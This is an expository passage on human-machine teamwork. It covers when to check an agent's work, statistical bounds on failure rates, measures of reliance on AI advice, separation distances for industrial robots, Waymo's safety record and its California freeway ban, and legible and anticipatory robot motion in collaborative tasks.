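When a task has many steps, people must also decide when to check the agent's work. If an agent has a 2 per cent chance of failing at each of 30 independent steps, the chance of at least one failure is about 45 per cent, and an early mistake may spoil everything that follows. But checking every step can take as long as doing the task. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, built a model that places checks where they minimise the expected total time, including the time to find a mistake, correct it and redo later steps. They tested it with 48 people who supervised agents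 and corrected the agents' mistakes. Compared with checking only at the end, intermediate checks cut the time by 13.54 per cent, and 39 of the 48 people preferred them.

### How many clean trials support a failure rate

To use the checking rule, the hospital needs a value for *p*, the letter-writing system's true failure rate. Suppose it tests the system *n* times and finds no faults. If the trials are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 3/*n*, which is therefore the upper 95 per cent confidence bound on the failure rate. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons reporting series of more than 30 patients without complications.

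The hospital needs about 300 trials without a fault to support a failure rate of at most 1 per cent, the break-even rate for the letters. If the true rate were above 1 per cent, fewer than one in twenty series of that length would have no faults. A single fault among the 300 raises the upper bound on the failure rate to about 1.6 per cent, and the hospital would then need 473 trials in total, with no second fault, to bring it back to 1 per cent.

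Higher stakes require much more testing. If a faulty letter wasted 5,000 minutes, the break-even rate would be 0.1 per cent, and it would take about 3,000 trials without a fault to show that the rate was no higher. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the same mathematics to tests that try to provoke harmful answers from AI systems. None of the eight sets of test prompts it reviews is large enough to support a rate of 0.1 per cent. A system that gives a harmful answer to one prompt in a thousand has a 59 per cent chance of giving none in a test of 520 prompts.

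The bound is not a best estimate, and Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, warn against using it in calculations that call for the expected rate. A screening test for a rare disorder had given about 13,000 correct negative results when Smith's newborn daughter became the first to test positive. Using the seemingly cautious 95 per cent bound as the false-positive rate puts her chance of having the disorder at 1.8 per cent, lower than the 5.3 per cent obtained from the expected rate, given what the three knew about the test.

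The checking rule also uses expected losses. Someone who started by assuming that every failure rate was equally likely could stop checking after 99 clean trials, when they would expect a rate below 1 per cent. The stricter standard of 300 clean trials suits a hospital that has to convince people who don't share its starting assumptions.

Both figures require independent trials. Running one letter 300 times mainly shows how the system handles that letter. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examines AI developers' published results of zero or nearly zero, and finds that an OpenAI result came from repeated attempts at one task. Anthropic counted tasks, with up to 30 attempts at each, and neither company's number can serve as *n*.

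The trials must also resemble the system's actual use. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) requires each kind of case to be as probable in the test as in operation. Suppose the letter-writing system fails on 0.2 per cent of patients with one illness and on 5 per cent of patients with several. If only 2 per cent of the test patients have several illnesses, the failure rate in the test will be about 0.3 per cent, and checking will seem unnecessary. On a ward where 30 per cent have several, the rate is over 1.6 per cent, and the clerk should check. More trials with the same mix of patients would make the hospital more confident in the 0.3 per cent figure without revealing that it does not apply to the ward.

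This condition is easier to meet in collaboration, where designers have specified the machine's responses and can often list the situations that call for them. For an agent that accepts any request in plain words, nobody has a complete list of situations to sample from. The hospital can instead draw its test cases from recent requests and repeat the test when the requests or the system change.

### Deciding task by task who can rely on whom

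A machine is usually more reliable at some parts of a job than at others. In *Interdependence and trust analysis (ITA)*, Centeio Jorge, Jonker and Tielman (2024) offer a method for dividing a job between one person and one machine. They use "trust" to mean the belief that an agent will succeed at a task in a given context, which is looser than trust in the full sense. The method has four steps.

1. The designer of the team divides the job into tasks small enough that it is clear what doing each one alone or together would involve.
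2. For each task, the designer considers three possible performers: the person alone, the machine alone, and both together. Each receives a tick or a cross for whether they can do the task, whether they will do it, and whether outside factors such as permissions allow it.
3. A performer is feasible only with three ticks. From this the table derives which of five arrangements are possible: the person alone, the person with optional help from the machine, the machine alone, the machine with optional help from the person, or both together because the task requires it.
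4. The designer chooses one of the feasible arrangements for each task.

Centeio Jorge and colleagues illustrate the method with a person and a kitchen robot making fries.

| Task | Constraint | Feasible arrangements |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Washing | None | All five |
| Peeling | The person does not want to peel alone | The machine alone, the machine with her help, or both together |
| Chopping | The machine may not hold a knife | The person alone |
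| Frying | The person does not know how, and fears getting burnt | The machine alone |

An analysis of ability alone would have left the person to peel by herself, since she knows how. Willingness can also depend on the role. For example, someone might happily carry a light box alone but find it silly to carry it with a robot. Centeio Jorge and colleagues treat machines as agents with intentions too. For today's machines, willingness need only mean that the program will select the task when the time comes.

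The same analysis applies when a machine relies on a person. A program that passes unclear scans to a radiologist depends on her to read them before the patient goes home. The program's designer should therefore ask whether she is able and willing to do so, and whether she will be on duty.

Two firefighters and three researchers tried the method on a robot that searches a burning building. They agreed on a completed table, and four of the five said that it helps with planning. However, they found it hard to say whether a firefighter who steers the robot remotely is helping it or doing the task jointly with it. Centeio Jorge and colleagues suggest dividing such a task further, into deciding where to go and moving there. Participants also said that the answers change with the context, that some questions need more than a yes or no, and that the method lacks a criterion for choosing between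 feasible arrangements.

The checking rule can supply part of that criterion. A tick under "can" does not distinguish a failure rate of 3 per cent from one of 0.2 per cent, so the designer should record the rate and the number of trials behind it. For the discharge letters, the rule favours having a person check the machine's work if the rate is 3 per cent, and using the machine alone if it is 0.2 per cent. The rule does not cover other things that may matter to the choice, such as whether the clerk can bear a day of checking letters.

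### Measuring whether reliance is calibrated

Researchers often ask people how much they trust a system, but people who report high trust may still rely on it badly. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* reviews 22 studies that instead measured whether people relied on AI advice when they should have. In 20 of them, participants answered first, then saw the advice and could change their answer. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sets out the four outcomes that matter in this design.

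| First answer | AI advice | Final answer | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Correct reliance on the AI |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance |

*Relative AI reliance* is the rate at which a person switches to the AI's advice when her first answer was wrong and the advice is right. *Relative self-reliance* is the rate at which she keeps her first answer when it was right and the advice is wrong. Suppose a physician switches in 15 of 20 cases of the first kind and keeps her answer in 4 of 10 of the second. Her rates are 75 and 40 per cent, so she follows most of the good advice but also most of the bad.

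*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes that some researchers combine the two components into one number, and others only compare the joint accuracy of person and AI with the person's accuracy alone. A single number can hide which mistake a person tends to make. The physician is right in 19 of these 30 cases. A colleague with rates of 50 and 90 per cent, whose main fault is ignoring good advice, would also be right in 19. Training that made both more sceptical would help the physician but might harm the colleague.

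The two rates leave out cases where the person and the AI agreed from the start. An older approach, which 10 of the 22 studies follow, counts any final answer that matches wrong advice as over-reliance. But someone who had already made the same mistake may not have relied on the advice at all. The evidence is also narrow. Of the 22 studies, 20 used novices, 7 used simulated AI, and few followed how reliance develops over time.

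These measures also set a different standard from the checking rule, because they judge reliance case by case. A clerk who sends out letters unchecked because only 0.2 per cent are faulty will accept every faulty one. By these measures she over-relies each time, although checking would have cost more than it saved. Her reliance fits the system's failure rate even though she recognises none of its errors.

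When someone delegates a whole task, they usually have no first answer of their own to compare with the final one. Lijo proposes comparing complete pieces of work done with and without the AI, and having independent auditors look for errors without knowing which work used it. Dividing the time saved per task by the extra errors per task gives the time an error can take to deal with before the AI stops saving time overall. If the AI saves 18 minutes per task but lets through three more errors per hundred tasks, it saves time overall only when an error takes less than 600 minutes to deal with.

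## Coordination: separate goals in a shared space

When a hospital transport robot carrying linen meets a visitor looking for a ward, they only need to keep out of each other's way. Each detects the other, predicts where the other will be over the next second or two, and changes speed or direction if their paths would otherwise cross.

### Detecting, predicting and adjusting

The robot does this in a loop. Its sensors measure how far away the visitor is, and its software compares successive measurements to estimate her speed and direction. The software then predicts her path a short way ahead and slows, steers or stops the robot if the gap would become too small. The prediction can be crude because a new one soon replaces it. *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (Parma, Tonola and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller for a robot arm that repeats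 its calculation 500 times a second and looks ahead only as far as the arm needs to stop.

The visitor does something similar, but with more guesswork. Onnasch and Roesler point out that a bystander needs some mental picture of the robot and its actions to avoid colliding with it. She may expect it to stop for her or keep to the wall. If it does neither, she has to revise her expectation while it is moving towards her.

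Because the visitor and the robot both adjust, they can also get in each other's way. The visitor may step left to let the robot pass just as the robot steers to the same side, or each may stop and wait for the other. A designer can prevent some of this by giving the robot a fixed rule, such as always stopping first. The robot then loses time in a busy corridor, but visitors can learn what it will do.

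Coordination doesn't require knowing the other side's purpose, but it can help to know whether the other side is a person or a machine. Factory safety systems usually treat a driverless cart as a person, so a robot arm slows down for both. Himmelsbach, Wendt and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency*, propose letting the arm keep a smaller distance from carts, since hitting one costs only money. They tested thermal cameras for telling people from carts and could detect a person up to 4 metres away. But clothing and helmets hide body heat, so a system could mistake a well-covered worker for a cart and let the arm get too close.

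### The protective separation distance

Engineers can calculate how far an industrial robot must stay from people. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2016) set out the method in ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for robots that share a workspace with people. ISO (2025) has since moved most of the specification's requirements into ISO 10218-2, the standard for industrial robot applications, where a binding annex covers the separation distance.

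The idea is that the robot must be able to come to a standstill before a person can reach it. As Himmelsbach and colleagues quote it from the specification, the protective separation distance is

*Sp* = *Sh* + *Sr* + *Ss* + *C* + *Zd* + *Zr*.

- *Sh* is how far the person moves while the robot reacts and stops.
- *Sr* is how far the robot moves before it reacts.
- *Ss* is how far the robot moves while it is stopping.
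- *C* is how far a part of the body, such as an outstretched hand, can enter the monitored area before the sensor detects it.
- *Zd* and *Zr* allow for errors in measuring the positions of the person and the robot.

Suppose a person walks towards a robot at 1.6 metres per second while the robot moves towards her at 1.0 metre per second. The robot takes 0.1 seconds to react, then brakes at a constant rate and stops after another 0.3 seconds. The last three terms add up to 0.30 metres.

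| Contribution | Calculation | Distance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Person, while the robot reacts and stops | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) | 0.64 m |
| Robot, before it reacts | 1.0 × 0.1 | 0.10 m |
| Robot, while it stops | 1.0 × 0.3 ÷ 2 | 0.15 m |
| Intrusion and measurement errors | | 0.30 m |
| Total | | 1.19 m |

The third line divides by two because a robot that brakes evenly from 1.0 metre per second to zero averages half a metre per second. The person doesn't slow down in this calculation, so her movement accounts for more than half of the total.

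If the robot took another tenth of a second to react, both would keep approaching at full speed for that time, and the required distance would grow by 0.26 metres. Raising the robot's speed increases the distance even more, because a faster robot covers more ground and also takes longer to stop, which gives the person more time to approach. At 2.0 metres per second and with the same braking, the robot in the example would need 2.22 metres.

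Engineers can also use the distance to calculate the robot's maximum speed. If the person is 1.0 metre away, the robot in the example may move towards her at no more than about 0.78 metres per second. ISO/TS 15066 allows a robot to recalculate the distance as speeds change, so it can slow down gradually as someone approaches instead of stopping suddenly.

### What the calculation assumes about people

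Bricher and Müller (2025), in their *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods* for robot safety, explain that engineers assume a walking speed of 1.6 metres per second when no sensor measures how fast a person is moving, and 2.0 metres per second when the person is within half a metre. The designer therefore doesn't have to predict what a particular worker will do, only to assume that she might walk straight at the robot at any moment.

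This works only if the assumed speed is high enough. A child running down the corridor at 3 metres per second would cover 1.2 metres in the 0.4 seconds that the robot in the example needs to react and stop. The required distance would be 1.75 metres, and a robot that began to react at 1.19 metres would still be moving when the child reached it.

ISO 10218-2 does not cover that child or a corridor full of visitors, because it is for workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, and where the people near the robot are working adults. ISO noted in 2016 that the principles of its specification could be useful for other kinds of robot, and a hospital can use the formula. But the hospital would have to choose and justify its own figures for how fast people move, including people who run, fall or push a wheelchair.

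Figures for the robot's reaction time also need care, because the delay varies. Bricher and Müller measured it by having the robot's controller flash a light bulb in view of the camera and timing how long the arm took to slow down. The delay was longest when the flash came just after the camera had taken a picture, because the system then had to go through most of its steps twice. The longest delay matters for safety, since a person may step forward just after the camera takes a picture.

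*Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) points out that a walking robot has no fixed stopping time, because the time depends on how the robot keeps its balance and where it is in its stride. Engineers can only use the worst stop they have measured, and the study does not present the result as a certified distance. A humanoid can also walk towards the person, so the calculation has to include its approach speed.

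A distance of 1.19 metres protects someone only if the sensor, computer and brakes work. It allows for a sensor that is a few centimetres out, but if the sensor misses the person altogether, the robot will not slow down for them. Standards for control systems deal separately with the chance that one of these parts fails.

### The price of assuming the worst

A robot that always allows for someone walking straight at it will often stop for people who are about to turn away. Parma and colleagues compared a standard controller for a robot arm with two that also use the person's acceleration to predict how close she will come while the arm brakes. In a 15,000-second simulation, the arm averaged 15 per cent of its planned speed under the standard controller and completed 41 laps of its task, compared with 994 laps under one of the predictive controllers.

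Besides predicting better, the faster controller could move the arm off its planned path to avoid the person, whereas the standard one could only slow down or stop. Leaving the path can be dangerous, since the arm may hit equipment or confuse the person nearby. The second predictive controller limited these detours and reduced the average deviation by 63 per cent. The comparison was fair because all three controllers responded to the same recording of human movement, but it left out how people respond to the arm, for example by stepping back when it swerves towards them.

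In a working factory, many of the people who set off a robot's sensors are not working with it. In *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells*, Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues (2026) studied two factory cells in which a robot stops whenever someone enters a protected zone around it. A large zone lets the robot move fast, but passers-by often walk into it. A small zone causes fewer stops, but the robot must move slowly enough to stop in a shorter distance.

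The better size depends on how many people walk past, and nobody knows that when the factory installs the robot. Bajrami and colleagues therefore recorded people's movements with a camera over several shifts. They replayed the recordings against each permissible zone, counted the stops each would have caused, and weighed the time lost to stops against the time lost to slower movement. In one cell they proposed reducing the distance from 1.744 to 1.435 metres. Productivity across the two cells rose by 9 per cent on average.

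The camera data only inform a proposed zone, which a safety engineer reviews, so a tracking error could lead to a poor choice of zone but could not make the robot fail to detect someone. Companies were still reluctant to take part, and Bajrami and colleagues found no customers beyond the two firms. Changing a zone that has already passed its safety tests means assessing the risks again, so a zone can keep reflecting its designer's expectations about who will walk past long after the traffic has changed.

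### Driverless cars on city streets

Traffic involves the same kind of interaction at much higher speeds and among many more people. A driverless taxi shares a goal with its passenger, who has chosen the destination, but not with a cyclist in the next lane, who is using the same road to go somewhere else. Drivers may also tacitly agree to avoid accidents, but coordination doesn't depend on such an agreement.

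Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, has published an analysis of 271.3 million miles that its cars drove without a human driver up to the end of June 2026. The cars were in 0.67 crashes that caused an injury per million miles, 82 per cent fewer than the 3.77 expected of human drivers in the same areas. The count includes crashes that were someone else's fault.

The improvement varies with the type of crash.

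| Crashes causing an injury | Expected with human drivers | Waymo |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 |

At an intersection, a car that watches every direction at once and gives way in good time can often prevent a crash by itself. It has less control over whether the driver behind it brakes. This may explain why rear-end crashes fell by only 48 per cent, although the totals don't show which vehicle hit the other. If it does, these crashes show the limit of what one side can do when the other fails to anticipate it.

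A comparison with human drivers depends on accurate figures for the humans. Waymo raised the human crash figure to account for a national estimate that 32 per cent of injury crashes aren't reported to the police. It also adjusted for where in each city its cars drive most. The first correction favours Waymo, but without it the reduction would still be about 74 per cent.

The figures come from Waymo, which sells the rides, but they are based on crash reports that it must file with the federal government and that other researchers can check. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) describes an independent analysis by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which covered about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and found 68 per cent fewer police-reportable crashes than for human drivers. Austin was an exception, with a higher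 rate than for human drivers. Waymo's later figures show 84 per cent fewer injury crashes there. The two analyses cover different years and count different crashes, so both may be correct.

### The freeway closure

On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101 in California, according to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Six days later, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that cars had repeatedly entered work zones, and that a widely shared video showed one trying to pass police who were holding back traffic. Waymo then stopped its freeway rides in the rest of the country. It had offered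 them in five of its 13 operating areas, according to Aguilar Prieto's *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (2026).

The ban and the crash statistics are compatible because they concern different risks. A pedestrian crossing a street in San Francisco has good reason to think that a Waymo car is less likely to injure her than a car with a human driver. A road worker behind a line of cones on a freeway can conclude very little from the same statistics, because Waymo's comparison with human drivers excludes freeways. Crash counts also exclude cars that enter a closure without hitting anything, however frightening this is for the people working there.

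Millions of miles elsewhere also don't make up for a lack of experience with closures. If the cars had passed 100 freeway closures without a mistake, the rule of three would support the claim that they fail at no more than 3 per cent of closures, whatever their record on city streets.

The ban doesn't show that Waymo's cars are more dangerous on freeways than human drivers, either. Showing that would require the number of closures the cars passed correctly and the rate at which human drivers enter closures by mistake. But regulators had reason to act before they had these figures. If one human driver misreads a row of cones, the next may still read it correctly, but cars that run the same software are likely to make the same mistake in the same place. Three of them entered the closure on Route 101.

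For the road worker, the incident is a failure of coordination. The workers had signalled their work by closing a lane, and the cars did not adjust.

### Checking a driving policy that nobody wrote out

Driverless cars learn much of their behaviour from data, so nobody has listed everything they might do. Their interaction with other road users is still coordination, but engineers have no written rule from which to predict what a car will do when, for example, a police officer waves it through a red light.

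One way to deal with this is to put fixed limits around the learned behaviour. The separation distance depends on speeds and times, not on how the robot chose its path, so a separate controller can enforce it on any machine if engineers can measure how that machine brakes. Parma and colleagues note that researchers have used the same type of mathematical constraint to correct unsafe commands from learned controllers.

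Such limits do not cover every mistake that matters. A controller that only keeps the car a safe distance from people and vehicles could let it drive into an empty lane behind a row of cones, so the car also has to recognise that the lane is closed.

A car that misreads a situation can do harm even with a response that is usually sensible. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) recounts how another company's driverless taxi dragged a pedestrian across a street in San Francisco. Its software had misclassified what had happened, so the car began to pull over when it should have stayed still. A test of whether the car could pull over safely would not have revealed the problem.

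The checks therefore have to cover situations as well as rules. For a freeway permit, a regulator could ask how many closures, police stops and stranded vehicles the cars had met, and how often a car had responded wrongly, whether or not it hit anything. Staged closures on a test track could add cases that are rare on the road. Since new software can change the behaviour of every car at once, a company would need to repeat the tests after a major update. Regulators can also base permission on the evidence for each type of road, as California did when it barred the cars from freeways but still allowed them on city streets, where their record is much stronger.

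### Whether people are fair to machines

Visitors and pedestrians adjust to machines too, and may do so selfishly. Someone who knows that a transport robot always stops can walk in front of it. A driver who would let another person merge may see no reason to do the same for an empty car.

*Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus et al., 2021) studied this question using games in which people's interests partly conflict. Over nine experiments, participants played against either another person or an AI agent. In the trust game, the first player can settle for a small payoff for both or leave the decision to the second player, who can then divide a larger sum fairly or keep most of it. The game of chicken resembles two drivers meeting on a narrow road. Each would rather go first, but if neither gives way, both do badly.

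Participants expected the AI agents to be as considerate as people, but they were less considerate toward the agents in return and took advantage of an agent's generosity more often than a person's. This is evidence against the explanation that people treat machines badly because they expect machines to treat them badly.

This behaviour varies between countries. In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (2025), Karpus and colleagues compared participants in the United States and Japan using the trust game and the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by exploiting the other but both do worse if both try than if both cooperate. The Americans exploited artificial agents more than they exploited people. The Japanese participants treated the two much alike and reported feeling about as bad after exploiting either, while the Americans felt less guilt about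 exploiting a machine. A comparison of two countries can't show which of their many differences explains the results, and choosing between payoffs on a screen differs from making a choice in traffic.

Whether exploiting a machine is unfair is also debatable. A visitor who keeps blocking a transport robot does not wrong the robot if it has no experiences, but may delay a nurse who is waiting for linen. Similarly, drivers who refuse to let a self-driving car merge may delay a passenger inside. The person blocking the machine may never see the people they delay.

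Designers therefore have to anticipate whether people will make way for a robot as well as where they will step. A hospital robot that gives way to everyone may be safe but fail to deliver its linen at visiting time. Making it push forward would get it through only by reducing the distance that protects people. The hospital can instead send it down a service corridor, or have it ask aloud for room and test on a crowded afternoon whether people move.

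## Collaboration: a shared goal and behaviour laid out in advance

A surgeon needs more from a robot that hands her instruments than a visitor needs from a robot he passes in a corridor, because she and the robot are working on the same operation. When she puts down a scalpel, a robot that was only coordinating with her would have to keep clear of her hand. A collaborating robot's program must treat the movement as a step towards their shared goal, and register that she has finished cutting and will soon want the next instrument.

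The two also have to time their work to each other, because the gripper and the surgeon's hand have to meet in a handover. If the instrument comes late, she waits with an open wound in front of her, and if it comes early, the arm is in her way.

### One handover, step by step

Suppose the robot works through a fixed list of instruments. The surgeon has just used the scalpel, and the next entry is a clamp.

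1. *Detection.* A camera registers that the scalpel is back on the tray and that the surgeon is holding out an open hand.
2. *Inference.* The program finds the clamp after the scalpel in its list and treats the open hand as a request for it.
3. *Motion.* The arm picks up the clamp and brings it to her palm, handle first.
4. *Release.* Sensors in the gripper measure how hard she is pulling, and the gripper opens once she has a firm hold.
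5. *Correction.* If she draws her hand back or says "no", the arm stops, withdraws and waits for her to name another instrument.

Any of these steps can fail while the others work. The surgeon may hold out her hand to reach for a swab rather than to take the clamp. A gripper that opens at the slightest touch will drop the clamp, and one that needs a hard pull will make her tug at it.

A fixed list also makes some corrections difficult. Suppose a blood vessel starts to bleed and the surgeon grabs the clamp from the tray herself. If the program doesn't register this, the robot will offer her the clamp next, and then every later instrument one step late. Designers therefore have to plan how the surgeon can leave the usual order and how the robot then returns to the correct step.

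A robot can save time by predicting a request before the person makes it. *Anticipatory robot control for efficient human-robot collaboration* (2016) describes a robot that monitored where its user was looking, predicted what the user wanted and started to act. It responded to requests and finished the task 2.5 seconds faster on average than a robot that waited to be asked. But a surgeon may look at an instrument without wanting it, so a robot that starts early must be able to stop partway through a movement.

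### Predictable and legible motion

The surgeon has to interpret the robot's movements too. Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, distinguish two inferences she might make. If she knows the robot is fetching the clamp, she expects its arm to move a certain way, and motion that matches her expectation is *predictable*. If she doesn't know the robot's goal, she has to work it out from the movement, and motion that lets her do so quickly and confidently is *legible*.

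Legibility and predictability can conflict, although they sound like the same quality. Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, compare them to handwriting. People take care to write legibly for others, but their friends would expect to find their ordinary scrawl in a diary, where it is predictable even if it is hard to read.

Both formulas start from a cost *C*, which the observer expects the robot to keep low. It could simply be the length of the path. The most predictable path to a goal is the cheapest one, and the score of any path falls exponentially as its cost rises:

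Predictability(*path*) = exp(−*C*(*path*)).

For legibility, suppose the robot's hand started at *S* and has reached *Q*. The model gives each possible goal *G* a probability proportional to

P(*G*) × exp(−*C*(*S* to *Q*) − *V*(*Q*, *G*)) / exp(−*V*(*S*, *G*)).

Here P(*G*) is how likely the goal seemed beforehand, and *V* is the cost of the lowest-cost route from a point to the goal. A goal is probable if the path so far, plus the lowest-cost route from there to the goal, costs little more than the lowest-cost route from the start. A path's legibility is the average probability of the true goal during the movement, weighted toward earlier moments.

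For example, two instruments lie in a row 40 cm in front of the robot's hand, one 6 cm left of centre and the other 6 cm right of it. The robot is reaching for the one on the right. The cost is the path's length in centimetres, and both goals seem equally likely at first. The table compares a straight path with one that first swings out to the right.

| Path | Position after 10 cm forward | Distance to left instrument | Distance to right instrument | Probability of right instrument | Total length |
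| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Straight | 1.5 cm right of centre | 30.92 cm | 30.34 cm | 64% | 40.4 cm |
| Bent | 8 cm right of centre | 33.11 cm | 30.07 cm | 95% | 42.9 cm |

A quarter of the way along, an observer can be almost certain of the robot's goal if it takes the bent path, while on the straight path they are still largely guessing. However, the bent path is 2.4 cm longer, so its predictability score is only about 9 per cent of the straight path's. The exact figures depend on how strongly the observer expects the robot to keep its path short.

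Predictable motion is therefore probably best for a surgeon who knows the list. Legible motion is more useful to an assistant who doesn't know the list, or to the surgeon once the operation departs from it.

Dragan and Srinivasa tested the distinction between predictable and legible paths with 432 people, who watched videos of a dot, a two-armed robot called HERB or a person reaching for one of two objects. Some participants imagined the path beforehand and rated how well the video matched it. The predictable path matched better for the dot and the person, but not for HERB. Other participants stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew the goal. On a score that rewarded fast and correct answers, the legible paths averaged 6.75 and the predictable ones 5.73, compared with 2.5 for random guessing.

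To find out why, they asked five more people how they expected HERB to move, and got five different answers. One person thought its large hand would knock over the other object, and another thought it would move one joint at a time. The formulas are only as accurate as the cost function they assume, and people disagree about what an efficient movement looks like for an unfamiliar machine. The effects in the main experiment were also small.

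In a second experiment, with seven degrees of exaggeration and usable answers from 297 people, exaggerating a movement made it more legible only up to a moderate amount. Dragan and Srinivasa then showed 90 people only the first half of a movement. Those who saw the most exaggerated version were less confident about the goal than those who saw the moderate one, and more likely to think the dot was heading for neither object. A legible path bends away from the other possible goals, so it can also pass closer to an obstacle than people expect. An arm that moves legibly among people therefore still needs a separate limit on how close it may come to them.

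The observer's position also matters. A swing to the right may be obvious to the surgeon but hardly visible to a nurse at the side of the table. *SLOT-V* (2022) describes a method that projects the path and the possible goals into the observer's view before calculating legibility. The arm can take only one path, though the nurse and the surgeon might need different ones.

In her thesis, *Legible Robot Motion Planning* (2015), Dragan also tested such motion in a physical task that people and a robot did together. The results suggest that it improves performance and makes people more comfortable. But most studies of robot motion take place in laboratories or public spaces. *But where are you going*, a paper on mobile robots at work, points out that other factors may matter more in industry.

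*Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) addresses how clearly a robot should express its intent, using a type of generative model that learns from examples. If such a model produced the arm's path, nobody would have laid out the movement in advance. By Schmidt and Loidolt's definitions, the handover would then be cooperation, even if the list of instruments stayed fixed.

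### Acting before the person has finished

In Hoffman and Breazeal's (2007) *Cost-Based Anticipatory Action Selection for Human–Robot Fluency*, a person and a simulated robot built carts in a computer game. The person carried parts to a workbench, and the robot fetched the tool that joined them: a welder, a rivet gun or one of two wrenches.

A reactive version of the robot waited until the parts were on the bench before it fetched a different tool. An anticipatory version counted how often the team had needed each tool after each earlier state of the bench and turned the counts into probabilities. It then compared the expected time of fetching a tool, returning the one it held, exchanging it for another, or waiting.

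If a robot saves 4 seconds by fetching the right tool early and loses 6 by fetching the wrong one, acting early saves time on average only if it picks the right tool more than 60 per cent of the time. This is harder when the person is inconsistent. In one simulation, when the person always brought the same part next, the robot began to fetch the welder in advance at the fifth repetition. When the person brought that part only 70 per cent of the time, waiting remained the better choice for 12 repetitions.

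The designers had fixed the robot's possible actions and its rule for choosing among them, but the robot learned the probabilities while it worked. Anyone with the counts could calculate its next move, so this is still close to collaboration.

Hoffman and Breazeal recruited 32 people at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) to build ten carts each, without telling them whether the robot would adapt. The researchers could use performance data from 27 participants, 14 who worked with the reactive robot and 13 who worked with the anticipatory one. The ratings in the last row come from all 32.

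| Measure | Reactive robot | Anticipatory robot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of time when person and robot were both moving | 22.7% | 32.2% |
| Total delay per cart between the person putting down parts and the robot using its tool | 14.6 s | 10.4 s |
| The same delay in the second half of the session | 14.4 s | 6.8 s |
| Agreement that the robot seemed committed to the team's success, from 1 to 7 | 2.8 | 5.0 |

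Participants' best cart-building times were significantly shorter with the anticipatory robot, but their average times were not. The time people stood idle did not differ significantly either, although *Symon and The Factory*, MIT Media Lab's summary of the project, lists it among the differences. Hoffman and Breazeal suspect that ten carts were too few. Some participants noticed that the robot's behaviour was changing and tried different building orders to find out why, which made their actions harder to predict.

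Both groups gave ratings between 6 and 7 when asked whether they trusted the robot to do the right thing at the right time. This is trust in the loose sense, and people can also have it in a robot that always waits. One participant wrote that the reactive robot "never let the human down with its predictability". The anticipatory robot's higher ratings for commitment show only how committed it seemed to people, since all it did was compare expected times.

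In a follow-up experiment, *Anticipatory Perceptual Simulation for Human-Robot Joint Practice*, Hoffman and Breazeal found that a different method of anticipation made the work significantly more efficient. Participants credited the anticipatory robot with more human qualities, but they also blamed themselves more. Designers should take this self-blame seriously, because users who think a fault is their own may not report it.

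### Swapping roles in training

A person and a robot can also learn to anticipate each other before the real work begins. Nikolaidis and Shah (2013), in *Human-Robot Cross-Training*, borrowed a method from human teams, whose members sometimes swap jobs during training. In their task, the person placed screws in three positions and the robot drilled them. Some people preferred to place all the screws first, while others wanted the robot to drill each one before they placed the next.

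The robot's program kept an estimate of how likely the person was to take each possible next step, and a value for each of the robot's own actions. When they trained in their normal roles, the program updated its estimate of the person's behaviour. They then swapped, so that the person did the drilling and the robot placed the screws. Whenever the person chose an action in a given situation, the program raised that action's value by a fixed amount:

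new value = old value + *r*.

After each round, the program calculated a new plan from both sets of numbers. The training took place in a virtual environment, and the robot always started with a plan that clearly differed from the person's stated preference.

The experiment had 36 participants. Some swapped roles with the robot, and the rest rated each of its actions as good, neutral or bad. When they later carried out the task, the teams that had swapped roles spent 71 per cent more time with both members moving, and their human members were idle for 41 per cent less time. Those participants also rated the robot's performance and trustworthiness more highly.

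Nikolaidis and Shah also measured how uncertain the program remained about the person's next step. Two equally likely steps give an uncertainty of 1 bit, while probabilities of 90 and 10 per cent give 0.47 bits. Swapping roles did better on this measure too. *Improved human–robot team performance through cross-training*, a later article by Nikolaidis, Lasota and colleagues (2015), discusses using the measure to detect human errors during the work.

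Some of the benefit may come from demonstration rather than from taking the other's role, and the comparison doesn't distinguish the two. A person who does the robot's job shows it the right action directly, whereas a rating only indicates whether the action the robot chose was good. To separate the two effects, researchers could add a group that demonstrates the robot's job while another person, instead of the robot, places the screws.

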